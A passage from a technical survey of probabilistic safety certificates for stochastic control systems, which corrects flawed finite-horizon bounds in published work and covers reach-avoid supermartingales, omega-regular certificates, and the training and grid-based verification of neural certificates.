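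0.8 + 0.2 · 2⁻ᵀ.

At T = 2, the claimed bound is 0.85, but the true value is 0.81. As T grows, the claimed bound approaches 0.8, while the true value approaches 0.

The formula fails in the same way on the running example. Take r = 1.2, s₀ = 0.2 and B(s) = s². The expected next value is 0.25s² + 0.2352, so the conditions hold with α = 4 and β = 0.2352. This gives L = 0.3136, and the formula gives a safety probability of at least 0.686 for every T. But repeating the earlier two-step calculation from s = 0 gives two triangles of error pairs that lead to failure, each of area 0.138 in a square of area 5.76, so their combined probability is 0.048. From any other safe state, one triangle grows and the other shrinks, but their combined area never falls below its value at s = 0. A run that is still safe therefore has at least a 4.7 per cent chance of failing in the next two steps. By T = 16 the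 safety probability is below 0.686, and by T = 200 it is below 0.01.

The proof wrongly applies the condition on the expected next value to the stopped process at every step, even after the process has stopped at an unsafe state, where the condition doesn't hold by assumption. In the example with r = 1.2, a run that has stopped at an unsafe state with B = 1 would have to satisfy 1 ≤ 0.25 + 0.2352, which is false. Requiring the condition at unsafe states as well would not help, because a stopped process no longer follows the system's dynamics.

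The conference version by Zhi and colleagues has the same statement without a side condition and lists the theorem among its new results. Santoyo and colleagues had published the formula with its side condition in 2019.

Anyone who has computed such a bound can correct it without training a new certificate. If L is at least 1, the bound is valid. Otherwise, the geometric bound holds with the same B and β. In the example with r = 1.2, the corrected bound at T = 2 is 0.56, while the printed formula gives 0.70.

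### Upper bounds from a rising certificate

All these certificates can only support approving a controller, not rejecting it. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) notes that c-martingale methods typically give lower bounds on the probability of safety but no upper bounds, and proposes new conditions for obtaining upper bounds. *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2024) also seeks both upper and lower bounds, in its case on the probability of leaving the safe set within a fixed time.

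For an upper bound over T steps, Zhi and colleagues require that

- 0 ≤ B(s) ≤ β for every safe state s, with 0 < β < 1,
- B(s) lies between a constant α > β and 1 + β for every unsafe state s,
- E[B(s') | s] ≥ B(s) + c for every safe state s, with c ≥ 0.

They conclude that the safety probability over T steps is at most

1 − B(s₀) − cT/2 + β.

This theorem is also false. For the machine, let β = 0.5, with B = 0.5 while it works and B = 1.5 once it is broken. The expected rise is 0.1 · 1 = 0.1, so c = 0.1 and the claimed upper bound is 1 − 0.05T. At T = 17 this is 0.15, which is below the true safety probability of 0.9¹⁷ ≈ 0.167. From T = 21 the bound is negative. The conference version contains the same theorem and presents it as new.

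The proof again fails to account for stopping. It assumes that the expected value of B rises by c at every step, but B stops changing once a run fails, so only the surviving runs contribute to the rise.

Counting only those runs gives a correct bound. Let Q be the probability that the system is still safe after T steps. At the start of each of the T steps, the probability that the system is still safe is at least Q, so each step raises the expected stopped value by at least cQ. After T steps it is at least B(s₀) + cTQ. It is also at most

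βQ + (1 + β)(1 − Q) = 1 + β − Q,

because B is at most β on the surviving runs and at most 1 + β on the failed ones. Combining the two inequalities gives

Q ≤ (1 + β − B(s₀))/(1 + cT).

For the machine this is 1/(1 + 0.1T), or 0.37 at T = 17.

The corrected bound falls slowly as T grows, but dividing the horizon into blocks makes it fall much faster. Let m be the smallest value of B on the safe states. From any safe state, the probability of surviving n more steps is at most

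ρ = (1 + β − m)/(1 + cn).

A run that survives several blocks of n steps starts each block in a safe state, so the probability of surviving k blocks is at most ρᵏ. For the machine, blocks of one step give a bound of (1/1.1)¹⁷ = 0.198 at T = 17, close to the true probability of 0.167. The block bound uses the same certificate, so it requires no extra computation. It helps only if ρ is below 1, which requires n large enough that cn exceeds β − m.

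### Why rising certificates are harder to find

In the running example with r = 1.2, B(s) = s² is not a rising certificate, even after rescaling. At s = 0.9 its value is 0.81, but its expected next value is 0.44, because the controller usually brings the state back towards the centre. A rising certificate must increase on average even there, so it has to be fairly flat over the safe region, with a large jump at the edge.

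It is enough for B to take three values. Let B be 0 for |s| < 0.6, 0.086 for 0.6 ≤ |s| < 1, and 1.086 on the unsafe set, so β = 0.086. From a state with |s| < 0.6, the next state has absolute value at least 0.6 with probability at least 2/7, so B rises by at least 0.086 · 2/7 = 0.0246 on average. From a state with 0.6 ≤ |s| < 1, the system enters the unsafe set at the next step with probability at least 1/12, which raises B by 1, and returns to the inner region with probability at most 0.68, which lowers B by 0.086. B therefore rises by at least 0.0833 − 0.0585 = 0.0248 on average, and we can take c = 0.0245.

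From s₀ = 0.2, the corrected bound at T = 200 is 1.086/5.9 = 0.184. Dividing the 200 steps into ten blocks of 20 lowers it to 0.042. Either bound refutes the exponential formula's guarantee of 0.686 and would justify rejecting the controller if the requirement were a safety probability of at least 0.5 over 200 steps.

The cap on B restricts the search. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* points out that requiring a bounded function limits common choices such as polynomials. A polynomial is bounded on a bounded state space, but it still has to stay below 1 + β at every unsafe state the system can reach. If it grows quickly beyond the edge of the safe set, scaling it down to fit under the cap also scales down c.

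### Upper bounds from a falling certificate

Another upper bound comes from a certificate that falls steadily and cannot change too much in one step. Suppose that

- B(s) ≥ 0 for every safe state s,
- E[B(s') | s] ≤ B(s) − ε for every safe state s, with ε > 0,
- B(s') − B(s) lies in a fixed interval [a, b] for every safe state s and every noise value in the support.

If T > B(s₀)/ε, the safety probability over T steps is at most

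exp(−2(εT − B(s₀))²/(T(b − a)²)).

B cannot keep falling and stay non-negative. After T steps, B should have fallen by at least εT on average, which is more than its starting value. A run can still be safe only if noise repeatedly pushed B above its expected course, and a long series of such pushes is unlikely because the change in B at each step is bounded.

For the proof, let Yₜ be the stopped value of B at step t, plus ε for every step taken before failure. The added amounts offset the expected fall, so Y is a supermartingale. If the system is still safe after T steps, then B is at least 0 and Y is at least εT. On such a run, Y has risen by at least

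ν = εT − B(s₀).

Wassily Hoeffding's inequality limits how likely this is. For any θ ≥ 0, a random change X with mean at most 0 and values in an interval of width b − a satisfies

E[exp(θX)] ≤ exp(θ²(b − a)²/8).

Applying this to the T successive changes in Y shows that the expected value of exp(θ(Y_T − Y₀)) is at most exp(θ²(b − a)²T/8). On every surviving run this exponential is at least exp(θν). The probability of survival is therefore at most

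exp(θ²(b − a)²T/8 − θν).

Choosing θ = 4ν/((b − a)²T) makes this as small as possible and gives the stated bound.

The inequality requires θ ≥ 0, so ν cannot be negative and the horizon must be at least B(s₀)/ε. Zhi and colleagues leave this condition out of the theorem in both versions. In the technical report it appears only in the last line of the derivation. They also require B to be negative on the unsafe states, which the proof doesn't need.

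Omitting the condition on T makes the theorem false for short horizons. For the machine, let B be 19 while it works and −1 once it is broken. The expected fall is 0.1 · 20 = 2, and the change is always 0 or −20, so ε = 2 and b − a = 20. For T = 1 the formula gives

exp(−2 · (2 − 19)²/400) = 0.236,

but the machine survives one step with probability 0.9. The difference is squared, so the formula treats being 17 below the threshold like being 17 above it. The bound becomes valid after 9.5 steps, where it equals 1, and decreases from there.

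The method comes from the analysis of random programs, where the event of interest is termination rather than failure. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* notes that such tail bounds can also estimate the probability that a program terminates within a bounded number of steps.

### Choosing between the bounds

The table lists the corrected conditions, with L = αβ/(α − 1) as before. All conditions on the average apply at safe states only.

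| Average behaviour of B | Further conditions | Safety probability over T steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by at most c | B ≥ 0 everywhere, B ≥ 1 on unsafe states | At least 1 − B(s₀) − cT |
| Next value at most B(s)/α + β | As for the linear lower bound, with α > 1, 0 ≤ β < 1 and L ≤ 1 | At least (1 − B(s₀))(1 − β)ᵀ |
| Next value at most B(s)/α + β | As for the linear lower bound, with α > 1, 0 ≤ β < 1 and L ≥ 1 | At least 1 − L + (L − B(s₀))α⁻ᵀ |
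| Rises by at least c ≥ 0 | B ≤ β on safe states, B ≤ 1 + β on unsafe states | At most (1 + β − B(s₀))/(1 + cT) |
| Falls by at least ε > 0 | B ≥ 0 on safe states, changes within [a, b], T > B(s₀)/ε | At most exp(−2(εT − B(s₀))²/(T(b − a)²)) |

Among the lower bounds the choice is easy, since the geometric or exponential bound is never worse than the linear one for the same B and β. The two kinds of upper bound are harder to rank. For the machine, a falling certificate with B = 0 in the working state and −1 in the broken state has ε = 0.1 and b − a = 1, so its bound is exp(−0.02T). The rising certificate gives 1/(1 + 0.1T), or (1/1.1)ᵀ with blocks of one step:

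| T | Rising certificate | Falling certificate | Rising certificate in blocks | True safety probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.135 | 0.00007 | 0.00003 |
| 200 | 0.048 | 0.018 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Without blocks, the rising certificate is better up to T = 133 and the falling one after that. The changeover can come much later when the expected movement of B is small compared with its largest possible change. In the running example with r = 1.2, subtracting the three-level certificate from 0.086 turns it into a falling one, with ε = 0.0245 and changes between −1.086 and 0.086. At T = 200 the falling certificate gives a bound of 0.845, compared with 0.184 from the rising one, and does not match it until about T = 5,500. Dividing the horizon into blocks of 20 steps gives 0.042 at T = 200.

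## Combining a proof with probability one and a probability bound

UniQQ looks for probability bounds only after it fails to prove safety with probability one. Another approach combines both guarantees in a single argument. It proves that once the system enters some region, it stays safe forever with probability one, and then bounds the probability that the system reaches this region before becoming unsafe.

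### UniQQ's three stages

Zhi and colleagues set a time limit for each search. In stage 1, UniQQ searches for an ordinary or k-inductive certificate of almost-sure safety and stops if it finds one. Otherwise, in stage 2, it searches for two certificates, one for a lower bound and one for an upper bound on the probability of safety over unlimited time. It stops if the lower bound is at least a preset threshold. If the lower bound is smaller, UniQQ goes on to stage 3 and searches for certificates that give linear bounds over T steps, or exponential ones if the user prefers.

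If stage 2 runs out of time, UniQQ reports a timeout without running stage 3. Stopping there is unnecessary because stage 3 uses nothing from stage 2. The trivial certificate B = 1 also always satisfies the conditions for the lower bound and proves a bound of 0, while the trivial certificate B = 0 always satisfies the corrected conditions for the upper bound and proves a bound of 1. UniQQ could therefore use the bounds 0 and 1 after a timeout in stage 2 and continue to stage 3.

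| Outcome | What one may conclude |
|---|---|
| Stage 1 finds a certificate | No noise values from the support ever lead from an initial state to an unsafe one |
| Stage 1 times out | Nothing |
| Stage 2 gives bounds l and u | The safety probability over unlimited time is between l and u, and over every finite horizon it is at least l. If u < 1, the system is not almost surely safe |
| Stage 2 times out | Nothing |
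| Stage 3 gives bounds l and u for T steps | The safety probability over T steps is between l and u. It is at least l over any shorter horizon and at most u over any longer one, including unlimited time |

In the running example with r = 0.7, stage 1 can succeed, and then the later stages are not needed. With r = 0.8, stage 1 cannot succeed, and the best lower bound in stage 2 is 0. Stage 3 can still use the certificate s¹⁶ to prove that a system that starts at 0.2 stays safe for five steps with probability at least 0.962.

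### Choosing the threshold, the time limit and T

Zhi and colleagues introduce the threshold so that UniQQ does not finish with a meaningless lower bound such as 0. A small threshold is enough for that, but it can end the run too early. Suppose a vehicle must complete a trip of 1,000 steps with probability at least 0.99, and stage 2 proves a lower bound of 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, UniQQ would stop there without computing the bound over 1,000 steps, which might be high enough for approval. The natural threshold is the required probability, and it should apply to the worst initial state.

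If the requirement covers unlimited time, stage 3 can justify rejecting the system but not approving it.

How long to spend on stage 1 depends on whether it can succeed. Searching for the worst errors usually takes much less computation than searching for a certificate. If the search for errors finds noise values that drive the system into the interior of the unsafe set, one can skip stage 1. One can also skip stage 2 if every safe state has at least some fixed chance of failing within a fixed number of steps, because then no positive lower bound exists. Both shortcuts apply in the running example with r = 0.8, so one can go straight to stage 3.

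The horizon T should come from how people will use the system. A controller that acts 50 times per second for ten minutes takes 30,000 steps. To prove a safety probability of 0.99 over that horizon with the linear bound, the certificate may rise by at most 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per step on average, even if it starts at 0. If the vehicle makes many trips and starts each one from a permitted initial state, the bounds multiply. A lower bound of 0.999 per trip gives at least 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905, for a hundred trips.

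The same B gives a bound for every T, so one can also use it to find the longest T for which the bound meets a required probability of safety. With r = 0.8 and B(s) = s¹⁶, the linear bound stays above 0.95 for up to six steps. An engineer who needs 0.95 between resets would have to reset this system at least every six steps, or find a better certificate.

### Joining the two proofs

Let R be a set of states from which the system stays safe forever with probability one. Let q(s) be the probability that the system, starting from s, enters R before it enters the unsafe set. Then the probability that the system stays safe forever from s is at least q(s).

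To prove this, we group the runs that enter R before failing by the step t of their first entry. The noise draws are independent, so the distribution of the run after step t depends only on the state at step t. This state is in R, so the run stays safe from then on with probability one, and it was also safe before step t. Each group therefore contributes its full probability to the safety probability, and these contributions sum to q(s).

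On the three-state chain, take R to consist of the harbour h alone. From a, the system enters h at the next step with probability 0.3 and gets another try with probability 0.6, so

q(a) = 0.3 + 0.6q(a),

which gives q(a) = 0.75. This is the exact safety probability. The only other way to stay safe is to remain at a forever, which has probability zero.

Stage 1 of UniQQ fails on this chain because a single step can lead from a to the unsafe state. However, a proof with probability one exists for h, and the joined argument uses it.

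The argument works the same way with continuous states. Suppose the sensor in the running example is more accurate near the centre, with an error uniform on [−0.3, 0.3] when |s| ≤ 0.5 and on [−1.2, 1.2] otherwise. From |s| ≤ 0.5, the next state has absolute value at most 0.25 + 0.21 = 0.46, so the system never leaves R = [−0.5, 0.5]. A start at 0.9 is not almost surely safe, because one error can move the state to 1.29. But from every safe state outside R, the next state is in R with probability at least 0.5 and unsafe with probability at most 0.203. If neither happens, the system is again in a safe state outside R, where the same limits apply. The system therefore reaches R first with probability at least

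0.5/(0.5 + 0.203) ≈ 0.71.

An ordinary certificate can also express this proof. Let B be 0 on R, 0.29 on the other safe states and 1 on the unsafe states. B does not rise on average outside R, and it stays at 0 inside R because the system never leaves. In general, once a worst-case proof shows that the system cannot leave R, we can set B to 0 there and check the averaged condition only at the remaining safe states. This makes the search for a certificate easier, but the combined argument cannot give a better bound than the best ordinary certificate, which is exact.

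### Reach-avoid supermartingales

For a general system, we need a certificate that bounds q(s) from below. It has to show that the system probably avoids the unsafe set and also that it arrives somewhere. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* introduces such a certificate, the reach-avoid supermartingale. Given a target set, an unsafe set that does not overlap it, and a probability p < 1, it is a continuous function V such that

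- V(s) ≥ 0 for every state s,
- V(s) ≤ 1 for every initial state s,
- V(s) ≥ 1/(1 − p) for every unsafe state s,
- for some ε > 0, E[V(s') | s] ≤ V(s) − ε at every state s outside the target with V(s) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

From every initial state, the system then reaches the target without first entering the unsafe set, with probability at least p.

The proof uses the level K = 1/(1 − p). We stop a run when it reaches the target or a state with V ≥ K, whichever comes first. V starts at 1 or lower, is never negative, and falls by at least ε on average at every step until the run stops. By Ville's inequality, V reaches K with probability at most 1/K = 1 − p. The expected number of steps before stopping is at most 1/ε, so the run stops with probability one. Hence, with probability at least p, the run stops at the target and V stays below K until then. Such a run has not visited an unsafe state, because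 V is at least K at every unsafe state.

On the chain, let the target be h, and set V(h) = 0, V(a) = 1 and V(u) = 3.9. For p = 0.74, the level K is about 3.85, so V(u) is high enough. The expected next value from a is

0.3 · 0 + 0.6 · 1 + 0.1 · 3.9 = 0.99,

so ε = 0.01 works. The same construction works for every p below 0.75 but not for 0.75 itself, since there V could not fall by a positive amount.

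V only has to decrease in expectation outside the target, because it cannot do so everywhere. A continuous function on a compact state space has a minimum, and the expected next value cannot be lower than that minimum. So the target has to contain every state where V is smallest. The paper also proposes proving plain safety by making the target empty. No such V exists if ε > 0, so this works only with ε = 0, which turns V into an ordinary certificate for the lower bound, scaled up by the factor K.

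The condition is limited to states where V is below K for a different reason. The failure probability bounded by Ville's inequality already includes every run that reaches K, so the proof doesn't depend on where the run goes next. Without this limit, the condition would also apply at the unsafe state u, which the system never leaves, and would require V(u) to be smaller than itself, which is impossible.

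A reach-avoid guarantee doesn't cover what happens after the system reaches its target. A system may reach the target safely with probability 0.99 and crash one step later. To guarantee permanent safety, we choose as the target a region R from which the system stays safe forever with probability one. If the system reaches R safely with probability at least p, then it stays safe forever with probability at least p.

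The paper allows p = 1 only when there is no unsafe set. But if stage 1 has already proved almost-sure safety, V only has to show that the system reaches the target. The system does so safely with probability one if V is non-negative and falls by at least ε on average at every reachable state outside the target.

One can also first find a function that proves arrival, then derive a safety bound from how much higher the function is on the unsafe set than on the initial states. In the paper's experiments, this gave much weaker bounds than searching for a function that proves both properties together, for example 47.9 per cent instead of 92.1 per cent on an inverted pendulum.

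### Regions that the system may leave

The states with V < K in the reach-avoid proof form a stochastic invariant, which is a set that contains every initial state and that the system leaves with probability at most 1 − p. Chatterjee, Novotný and Žikelić introduced stochastic invariants in 2017 to prove that probabilistic programs terminate. An ordinary invariant set is the special case p = 1.

Stochastic invariants can be used to prove many properties besides arrival. Suppose that, with probability one, either the property holds or the system leaves the set. Then every run that stays in the set has the property, apart from runs of total probability zero, so

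(probability of the property) ≥ 1 − (probability of leaving the set) ≥ p.

In *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025), Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues apply this to omega-regular properties. These are the properties of infinite runs that a finite automaton can recognise, such as "never enter the unsafe set", "from some time on, stay in the harbour" or "visit the charger infinitely often". In 2024, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy had proposed certificates that an omega-regular property holds with probability one, but Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues knew of none showing that it holds with at least a required probability below one.

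Suppose a robot on a line starts between 2 and 3, and at each step its position x changes by a random amount, uniform on [−2, 1]. Its charger occupies all positions x ≤ 0, and it gets stuck for good if it passes 100. Henzinger and colleagues use this random walk as their main example, with the charger's positions as their target set. The robot visits the charger infinitely often unless it gets stuck, so the probability of infinitely many visits is slightly less than one.

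One function bounds the probability of leaving the stochastic invariant. It is at most η < 0 at the start and at least 0 where the robot is stuck. Wherever its value is at most 0, it falls by at least ε on average, and all its possible changes lie in an interval of width M. The set of states where the function is negative is then a stochastic invariant, and the system leaves it with probability at most

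exp(8εη/M²).

This follows from Hoeffding's and Ville's inequalities. Call the function Z and let θ = 8ε/M². By Hoeffding's inequality, one step multiplies exp(θZ) on average by at most

exp(−θε + θ²M²/8) = 1.

So exp(θZ) is a non-negative supermartingale until Z reaches 0, where it equals 1. Its initial value is at most exp(θη), so Ville's inequality gives the bound.

Henzinger and colleagues use Z(x) = (5/16)x − 9, with η = −8, ε = 5/32 and M = 1. The stochastic invariant is the set of positions below 28.8, and the bound is e⁻¹⁰, or about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. The true probability of getting stuck is far smaller. Using Z(x) = x − 100 instead, with η = −97, ε = 1/2 and M = 3, lowers the bound to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

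A second function shows that the robot keeps returning to the charger. It must be non-negative and fall by at least a fixed amount on average at every position in the stochastic invariant outside the charger. At the charger, it may rise by at most a fixed amount on average. Henzinger and colleagues give a more complicated function, but one equal to 0 at the charger and x + 2 elsewhere is enough here. Outside the charger, this function falls by at least 0.5 on average, so the robot reaches the charger or leaves the invariant with probability one. The same argument applies each time it leaves the charger, so with probability one the robot either visits the charger infinitely often or leaves the invariant. With the published Z, it visits the charger infinitely often with probability at least 1 − 4.5 × 10⁻⁵.

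More complicated properties depend on the past, so the state must include memory. Henzinger and colleagues run an automaton alongside the system and treat the pair of states as a single state. The property becomes a requirement to visit certain automaton states infinitely often, and the automaton states from which this is no longer possible replace the unsafe set. Their automata sometimes have to guess. For example, for the property "from some time on, stay in the harbour", the automaton guesses when that time has come, and if the guess is wrong, the run fails. Both functions must satisfy their conditions for the same guess, because if one required the automaton to wait and the other required it to commit, the two proofs would describe different runs and could not be combined.

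### When such a certificate exists

Henzinger and colleagues point out that their certificates are incomplete: a property can hold with the required probability even when no certificate exists. For example, suppose the robot moves on the integers, one step left or right with equal probability, and the charger is at 0. The robot returns to 0 infinitely often with probability one, but the expected time to get there from 1 is infinite. If there were a function that fell by ε on average, this time would be finite, so no such function exists. Shrinking the region doesn't help, because the robot leaves every smaller region with probability one.

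*Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and Ichtchenko, 2026) replaces the fixed average fall with a weaker condition from earlier work on random programs. The function W is 0 at the charger and positive elsewhere, and away from the charger it does not rise on average. Wherever W = w > 0, it also falls by at least d(w) at the next step with probability at least g(w), where d and g are positive and never increase with w. For the robot on the whole numbers, W(x) = |x| works with d = 1 and g = 1/2.

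These conditions imply that the robot reaches the charger with probability one. By Ville's inequality, W reaches any given level N with probability at most W(s₀)/N. While W stays below N, every step lowers it by at least d(N) with probability at least g(N). Enough such falls in a row bring W to 0, and the chance of this has a positive lower bound that doesn't depend on the current state. The probability that W stays below N forever and the robot never reaches the charger is therefore zero. So the probability of never reaching the charger is at most W(s₀)/N for every N, and must be 0.

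Abate and Ichtchenko combine this condition with an ordinary safety certificate for the region. A run can also satisfy some properties by visiting a set A only finitely often, for instance "either stop using the narrow corridor or keep visiting the charger". For these properties, the certificate needs an additional set of states from which the probability of ever returning to A is at most some number below 1. With probability one, a run that visits this additional set infinitely often returns to A only finitely often.

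A suitable region provably always exists. If the property has probability one, the system stays in the region with probability one. If the property has a probability below one, we can choose a region so that the probability of staying in it is as close to the property's probability as desired, but there may be no region for which they are equal. Suppose a robot starts at depth 1 in a bog. At depth n, it climbs out with probability 2⁻ⁿ and otherwise sinks to depth n + 1. Once out, it keeps returning to its charger forever. The probability of climbing out is about 0.711. A region that contains every depth is too large, because the robot could sink forever without leaving it. A region that stops at depth 5 excludes the few runs that climb out from further down, so it gives a lower bound of only 0.702. A region that stops at depth 10 gives 0.7109, and no region gives the exact value.

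Suitable regions also exist for continuous states, but Abate and Ichtchenko's proof that the certificates are complete covers only systems whose states can be listed one by one, such as programs with integer variables. Neural controllers usually act on continuous states, and no complete certificate for arrival with probability one is known yet for such systems. Abate and Ichtchenko also leave the automatic search for their certificates to future work.

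## Training a neural certificate and checking it

Simple formulas such as s¹⁶ work as certificates in one dimension. With several state variables and a neural controller, guessing a formula rarely works, so many researchers train a neural network to serve as B. Training makes the conditions likely to hold, but only a separate check can prove that they do. Usually, a learner fits the network to the conditions at finitely many states, and a verifier then searches for states where the conditions fail. The learner adds these counterexamples to its training data and retrains the network, and the two steps repeat until the verifier finds no violation or time runs out. Researchers call this loop counterexample-guided inductive synthesis.

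The running example with a more accurate sensor near the centre illustrates the loop. Outside R = [−0.5, 0.5], the sensor's error is uniform on [−1.2, 1.2]. Once the system enters R, it never leaves, so for a lower bound over unlimited time, the averaged condition has to hold only at safe states outside R. Suppose the learner samples the states ±0.6, ±0.7, ±0.8 and ±0.9 and proposes B(s) = s². B falls on average at all of these states, by 0.035 at ±0.6 and by more further out. But the verifier finds a violation at 0.52, where B rises on average from 0.270 to 0.303. The learner adds this state, and its next candidate might be B(s) = |s|. The verifier accepts this function because it falls by at least 0.043 on average at every safe state outside R.

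### Turning the conditions into a loss

Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the network violates the conditions. Each condition becomes a hinge term, which is zero where the condition holds and grows in proportion to the violation. For the lower bound over unlimited time, Zhi and colleagues use four such terms for a network h:

- max{−h(s), 0}, averaged over all sampled states,
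- max{h(s) − ε, 0}, averaged over the sampled initial states, where ε is the highest value allowed there,
- max{1 − h(s), 0}, averaged over the sampled unsafe states,
- max{m(s) − h(s) + ζ, 0}, averaged over the sampled safe states, where m(s) is the mean of h over N randomly drawn next states and ζ is a safety margin.

The loss is a weighted sum of these averages. For B(s) = s², the last term is 0.032 at the state 0.52 if ζ = 0 and m(s) equals the true expectation.

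A loss averaged over many states can hide a serious violation. If the network violates a condition by 0.5 at one of 10,000 states, the loss rises by only 0.00005. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, by Badings and colleagues, penalises the largest violation among the initial states and the largest among the unsafe states. It still averages the violations of the step condition. The learner draws new random states in every pass and keeps the counterexamples in buffers of fixed size, where new ones replace a random fraction of the old.

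Badings and colleagues' learner also adjusts the controller, which makes a certificate easier to find. The guarantee covers only the adjusted controller, so a reviewer judging a particular controller needs to keep it fixed during training.

The expected next value in the loss can be computed with a formula instead of estimated from samples. Abate and colleagues compare the two approaches. On existing benchmarks, the formula version gave bounds tighter than or comparable to those of an earlier method for linear certificates. The sampled version matched the earlier method in over half of the cases.

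### Adding simulation results to the loss

The four hinge terms do not reward a tight bound. With ε = 1 and ζ = 0, even the trivial certificate h = 1 has zero loss. Zhi and colleagues therefore simulate many runs from each sampled initial state s, record the fraction f(s) that stay safe, and add the term

max{f(s) + h(s) − 1, 0}.

This term is positive when the bound 1 − h(s) is below the simulated frequency, so training with it lowers h(s). In the example, B(s) = |s| proves a safety probability of only 0.1 when starting from s = 0.9, whereas the true value is about 0.77. With f(0.9) = 0.77, the term equals 0.67 and reaches zero when h(0.9) falls to 0.23. For an upper bound, the term max{1 − f(s) − h(s), 0} raises h(s). Zhi and colleagues report that the extra term improved their lower bounds by 47.5 per cent on average.

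A bad simulation can make training fail, but it cannot make a correctly checked bound wrong, because the proof uses only the final network and the conditions it satisfies. Suppose a faulty simulator gives f(0.9) = 0.99. Training then drives h(0.9) towards 0.01. The true failure probability at that state is 0.23, and no valid certificate can be below it, so a correct verifier rejects any network with h(0.9) below 0.23. If the simulator gives 0.3 instead, the extra term disappears once h(0.9) is 0.7, and the resulting bound may be valid but weak.

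When simulations are used to estimate safety over unlimited time, f(s) tends to be too high, because every run has to end and one that would have failed later counts as safe. For a system that fails slowly, the extra term can then conflict with the other four, and giving it a smaller weight may help.

### Checking the network's values

The conditions on the values of B require bounds on the network over whole sets of states. Interval bound propagation computes these bounds by passing an interval through the network layer by layer, as in reachable-set analysis. The certificate |s| is a small network, ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s). On the initial interval [−0.2, 0.2], each neuron has an output in [0, 0.2], so the computed upper bound on B is 0.4. The true maximum is 0.2, because the two neurons are never both positive.

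If the condition on the initial states were B(s) ≤ 0.3, the check would fail even though the condition holds. Splitting the interval at 0 fixes this, because only one neuron is active on each half and the bound drops to 0.2. Verifiers therefore split undecided cells into smaller ones.

Badings and colleagues subdivide a cell only when doing so could help verify it. If the certificate violates its condition at the cell's centre, subdividing cannot fix the violation, so they call the point a hard violation and return it to the learner. If the condition holds at the centre but the stricter version for the whole cell fails, the verifier divides the cell, using smaller pieces when the shortfall is larger. It does not need to recheck cells that have already passed.

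### Bounding the expected next value

There is rarely an exact formula for the expected value of a neural network, but we can bound it from above by dividing the possible noise values into cells, multiplying each cell's probability by the largest value B can take at the next state for noise in that cell, and adding the products.

At s = 0.6 in the example, the next state is uniform on [−0.54, 1.14]. If the noise is split into four equally likely cells, the largest values of |s'| in the cells are 0.54, 0.30, 0.72 and 1.14, so the upper bound on the expectation is their mean, 0.675. This is more than B(0.6) = 0.6, so the check fails. With 40 cells the bound is 0.495, close to the exact 0.474, and the check succeeds.

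For an upper bound on the safety probability, the calculation uses the smallest value in each cell instead of the largest, because the certificate has to rise on average. Unbounded noise needs one extra cell for the tails. If noise values beyond some size have a total probability of 0.001 and B never exceeds 5, they add at most 0.005 to the expectation.

The weights must be probabilities, but the formula that Zhi and colleagues print weights every cell by the volume of the largest cell. For a cart that balances a pole, one of their noise levels is uniform on [−0.01, 0.01] for each of the four state variables, so the whole noise region has volume 0.02⁴ = 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ but probability 1. With equal cells, the printed formula would make the computed expected next value several million times too small, and the check would accept false certificates. The formula may be a misprint that does not appear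 in the program. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* gives the correct weights.

### From a grid to every state

So far the check covers the expectation at one state at a time. To extend it to all states, we use the Lipschitz constants L_f, L_π and L_B of the dynamics, the controller and the certificate. Take a grid such that every state s is within a distance τ of some grid point g, where distance means the sum of the absolute differences in the coordinates. For the same noise value, moving from g to s has these effects:

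- the action changes by at most L_π · τ,
- the state and the action together change by at most (1 + L_π)τ,
- the next state changes by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ,
- the value of B at the next state changes by at most L_B · L_f(1 + L_π)τ.

B(s) itself can also be lower than B(g) by up to L_B · τ. Adding the two amounts gives the margin of Zhi and colleagues,

ζ = τ · L_B · (1 + L_f(1 + L_π)).

If the expected next value at every grid point is at most B(g) − ζ, then at every state it is at most B(s).

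In the running example L_f = 1.2 and L_π = 0.7, so for B(s) = |s| the margin is 3.04τ. Outside R, B falls by at least 0.043 in expectation, which allows τ = 0.014, and 36 grid points cover the safe states there. If the expectation is bounded using 40 noise cells, the provable decrease is smaller and the check needs 70 points. The formula also overestimates how much the next state can change. It allows a change of 2.04τ, but the closed loop s' = 0.5s − 0.7δ changes it by only 0.5τ, because the controller counteracts the plant. Using the closed loop's Lipschitz constant would reduce the grid from 36 to 18 points.

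The computation needed grows quickly with the number of state variables. Suppose L_B = 5, L_f = 1.5, L_π = 3, and B falls by 0.01 at every grid point. The margin is then 35τ, so τ can be at most 0.01/35, or about 0.00029. With d state variables, a cell can have sides of length 2τ/d, because its corners must lie within τ of its centre. The square [−1, 1]² needs 7,000 cells along each axis, or 4.9 × 10⁷ points. The region [−1, 1]⁴ needs 14,000 along each axis, or about 4 × 10¹⁶ points. A computer that checks a billion points per second finishes the two-dimensional grid in about 0.05 seconds and the four-dimensional grid in more than 14 months. With ten noise cells for each of four noise variables, every point needs 10,000 evaluations, and the four-dimensional grid takes about 12,000 years.

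As printed, Zhi and colleagues' theorem requires checking only grid points that are themselves safe, which leaves a gap at the edge of the safe set. For example, with τ = 0.1 and grid points at 0.8 and 1, the safe state 0.99 is within τ only of 1, which is unsafe and therefore not checked. Checking every grid point whose cell contains a safe state closes the gap. Badings and colleagues do this with the states outside their target.

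### The strict-margin trap

The margin creates a more serious problem for the lower bound over unlimited time. A certificate for this bound must be nonnegative, and the grid check requires it to fall by ζ on average at every safe grid point. But it cannot fall where it is lowest, which is also true of a reach-avoid supermartingale.

To see what follows, let g be the safe grid point with the smallest value of B. The average of B over the next states from g is at most B(g) − ζ, so some noise value leads to a next state s' with B(s') ≤ B(g) − ζ. A grid point g' lies within τ of s', and therefore

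B(g') ≤ B(s') + τL_B ≤ B(g) − τL_B · L_f(1 + L_π) < B(g).

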